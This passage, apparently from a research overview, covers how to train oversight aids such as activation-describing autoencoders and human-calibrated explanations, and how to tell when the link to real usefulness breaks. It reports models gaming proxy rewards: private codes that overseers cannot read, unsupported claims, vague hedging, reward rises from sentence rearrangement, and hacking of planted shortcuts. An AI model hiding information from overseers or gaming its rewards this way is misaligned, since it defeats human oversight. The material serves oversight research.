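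Training with even the ordinary reward improved the model on all four tests. The science exam result is the most convincing, because the exam has known answers and doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Training on an imperfect rubric can therefore still be worthwhile, even if some of the benefit is lost by the end of training. But these experiments tested the quality of the answers, not whether they helped anyone oversee an AI.

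### Training descriptions of a model's activations

Evidence about oversight aids themselves comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). These describe a model's activations in text and are trained on how well a second model can reconstruct the activations from that text. The score is computed automatically, but it is still a proxy for usefulness.

Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 rounds on the activations of Qwen3-8B and repeatedly tested what the NLAs' descriptions revealed. Scores on every test improved greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores on two tests declined. One tested whether a description mentioned a plausible method behind a mathematical answer that the model gave without written reasoning. The other tested whether a description revealed the period in which a book excerpt was written. Scores for revealing a secret word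 kept improving for most of training.

The researchers suggest that longer training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that helps more with reconstruction. A description could even earn a high reward by copying the text the model was reading, which would give an overseer no new information.

They also tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward for accuracy. Applying it throughout training reduced false claims, but apparently by making the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that offered Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities, while the one trained with the accuracy reward mentioned a "likely university setting". Applying the reward only for a final 50 rounds worked much better. Claims became more accurate, and an LLM judge's vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Among the other tests, results got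 clearly worse only on the one for detecting artificially injected concepts.

Conversely, an aid can become more useful while its text gets worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models. To measure usefulness, they had another language model answer questions from the descriptions alone, and compared its answers with those it gave from the description of a closely related text with a different correct answer. The right description became increasingly helpful during training, so it was conveying details and not just the topic.

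Over the same period, the descriptions made more claims that the source text did not support, and became less clear and more repetitive. By the end, a reader could answer 77.5% to 84.2% of the questions about a text's properties correctly, although 77.8% to 83.7% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. The later descriptions would have scored lower on a rubric for accurate, well-written text, even though they were more useful. Usefulness here meant helping a reader answer set questions, so an overseer who believed each claim could still be badly misled.

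Reconstruction can improve without making the text worse. The ordinary reward can fail to credit useful information. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and a description narrows this to left or right. The average of those two directions is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the second model can't make a better single guess and the description earns nothing extra. Lek and colleagues instead give the second model a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. Ruling out up and down helps the model do this, so the description earns more.

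| | Questions answered correctly, ordinary reward | Same, new reward | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary reward | Same, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Writing defects also fell by more than a third. But the new method's descriptions were slightly worse for predicting how two of the three models would respond to a prompt, and most of the descriptions' claims were still unsupported.

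False claims can survive training because they carry information. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on artificial texts so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, each NLA's two models developed private codes, which are false phrases that the second model used to reconstruct the activation. A separately trained model made little use of those phrases in its reconstructions but still relied on the true claims. Like the separately trained model, a human overseer can't read the code.

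Dingeto also tried rewarding a public NLA for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The model changed how it arranged its sentences and the reward rose, but an independent check found no more such claims than before.

### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers can instead reward explanations for leading people to correct decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. Each explanation listed features to look for, without giving a verdict.

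1. *Collect decisions.* On a public website, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 judgements about 2,712 texts, with explanations written by three leading models. They were right only 51.3% of the time.
2. *Build a simulator.* The researchers trained small neural networks to predict what a person would decide after seeing a given text and explanation. On new texts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly.
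3. *Train the explainer.* A version of Qwen 3.6 wrote explanations, and the simulator's predictions determined the reward.
4. *Test with people.* New participants used explanations from the trained model or from models trained in other ways, in a randomized experiment.

If q is the simulator's probability that a person will decide correctly, the main part of the reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5).

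An explanation that gives people an even chance (q = 0.5) scores 0.31, one with q = 0.8 scores 0.78, and one with q = 0.1 scores −1.30. The logarithm heavily penalizes explanations that are likely to mislead, and the limit of −5 stops extreme predictions from dominating. Two further penalties discourage long explanations and large departures from the original model's writing.

People who used the resulting explanations were right an estimated 63.7% of the time. This was 8 to 12% better than with the other training methods, which included training on an AI judge's preferences and training the model to classify the texts itself. The comparison suggests that training on predicted decisions can help people more than training on apparent quality. It is better evidence than the rise from 51.3%, which involves different participants.

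The simulator is still only a stand-in for people, though, so longer training might produce explanations that work on the simulator but not on people. It was trained on explanations from other models and may not be accurate on new kinds. The penalties reduce this risk, but the final experiment with people is the essential safeguard.

The explanations might also steer people towards the right answer without helping them judge for themselves. A model that can tell which texts are AI-written could list only the features that support its conclusion. This would work well when the model was right but lead people to over-rely on it when it was wrong, so developers should separately report people's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong.

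The method also needs thousands of decisions on cases with known answers, and the simulator may become outdated if the task or the overseers change. A team may already have much of this data if its reviewers make many decisions that someone later checks.

### Signs that the link is breaking

Developers can watch for several warning signs while they train an aid.

| Sign | Example | What it can miss |
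|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while a stronger judge's score stalls or falls | Medical answers after step 240 (Yang and colleagues) | Flaws that neither judge's rubric covers |
| The total score rises while one quality falls | Conciseness in chat answers (Xia and colleagues) | Qualities with no criterion |
| The score drops when a separately trained model reads the aid | Private codes in NLAs (Dingeto) | Mistakes that both readers make |
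| Outputs become long and alike | Late in training, every science answer hit the length limit (Yang and colleagues) | Changes in content but not in form |

A constant gap between two judges' scores isn't a concern, since one judge may be more generous. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias can't make one judge's score fall while the other's rises.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that needs no second judge. They show the model a rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet rubrics' criteria without seeing them. In all four of their main runs, this measure followed the stronger judges' scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of theirs. But those scores came from the same rubrics, so the measure can't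 detect criteria the rubrics omit.

An AI agent can also search the training records for hacking. Wang and colleagues built one that compares early and late answers and uses calculations to test whether hacking occurred. It detected the hacking in all six runs where the model had learned to use a planted shortcut, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that checked one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

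### How often to measure performance again

These signs don't show whether overseers are doing better, so developers also have to repeat the performance test. No fixed number of training steps is safe, because planted shortcuts took hold at very different points in training.

A sensible schedule is to run cheap checks throughout, as Yang and colleagues did every 20 steps, and to measure performance at four points:

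- before training
- when an independent judge's score levels off
- whenever another warning sign appears
- on the version that developers intend to release

The tests in the middle can be small if they are meant to catch serious damage. By the earlier sample-size formula, developers would need only about 65 to 110 wrong answers per version to detect rises in over-reliance as large as those Wen and colleagues found. Confirming a small improvement in the final version would still take a full-sized experiment.

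Developers who use these tests to choose a checkpoint need new cases for the final test. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each gets 200 judgements, the highest-scoring one will on average appear almost five points better than it is.
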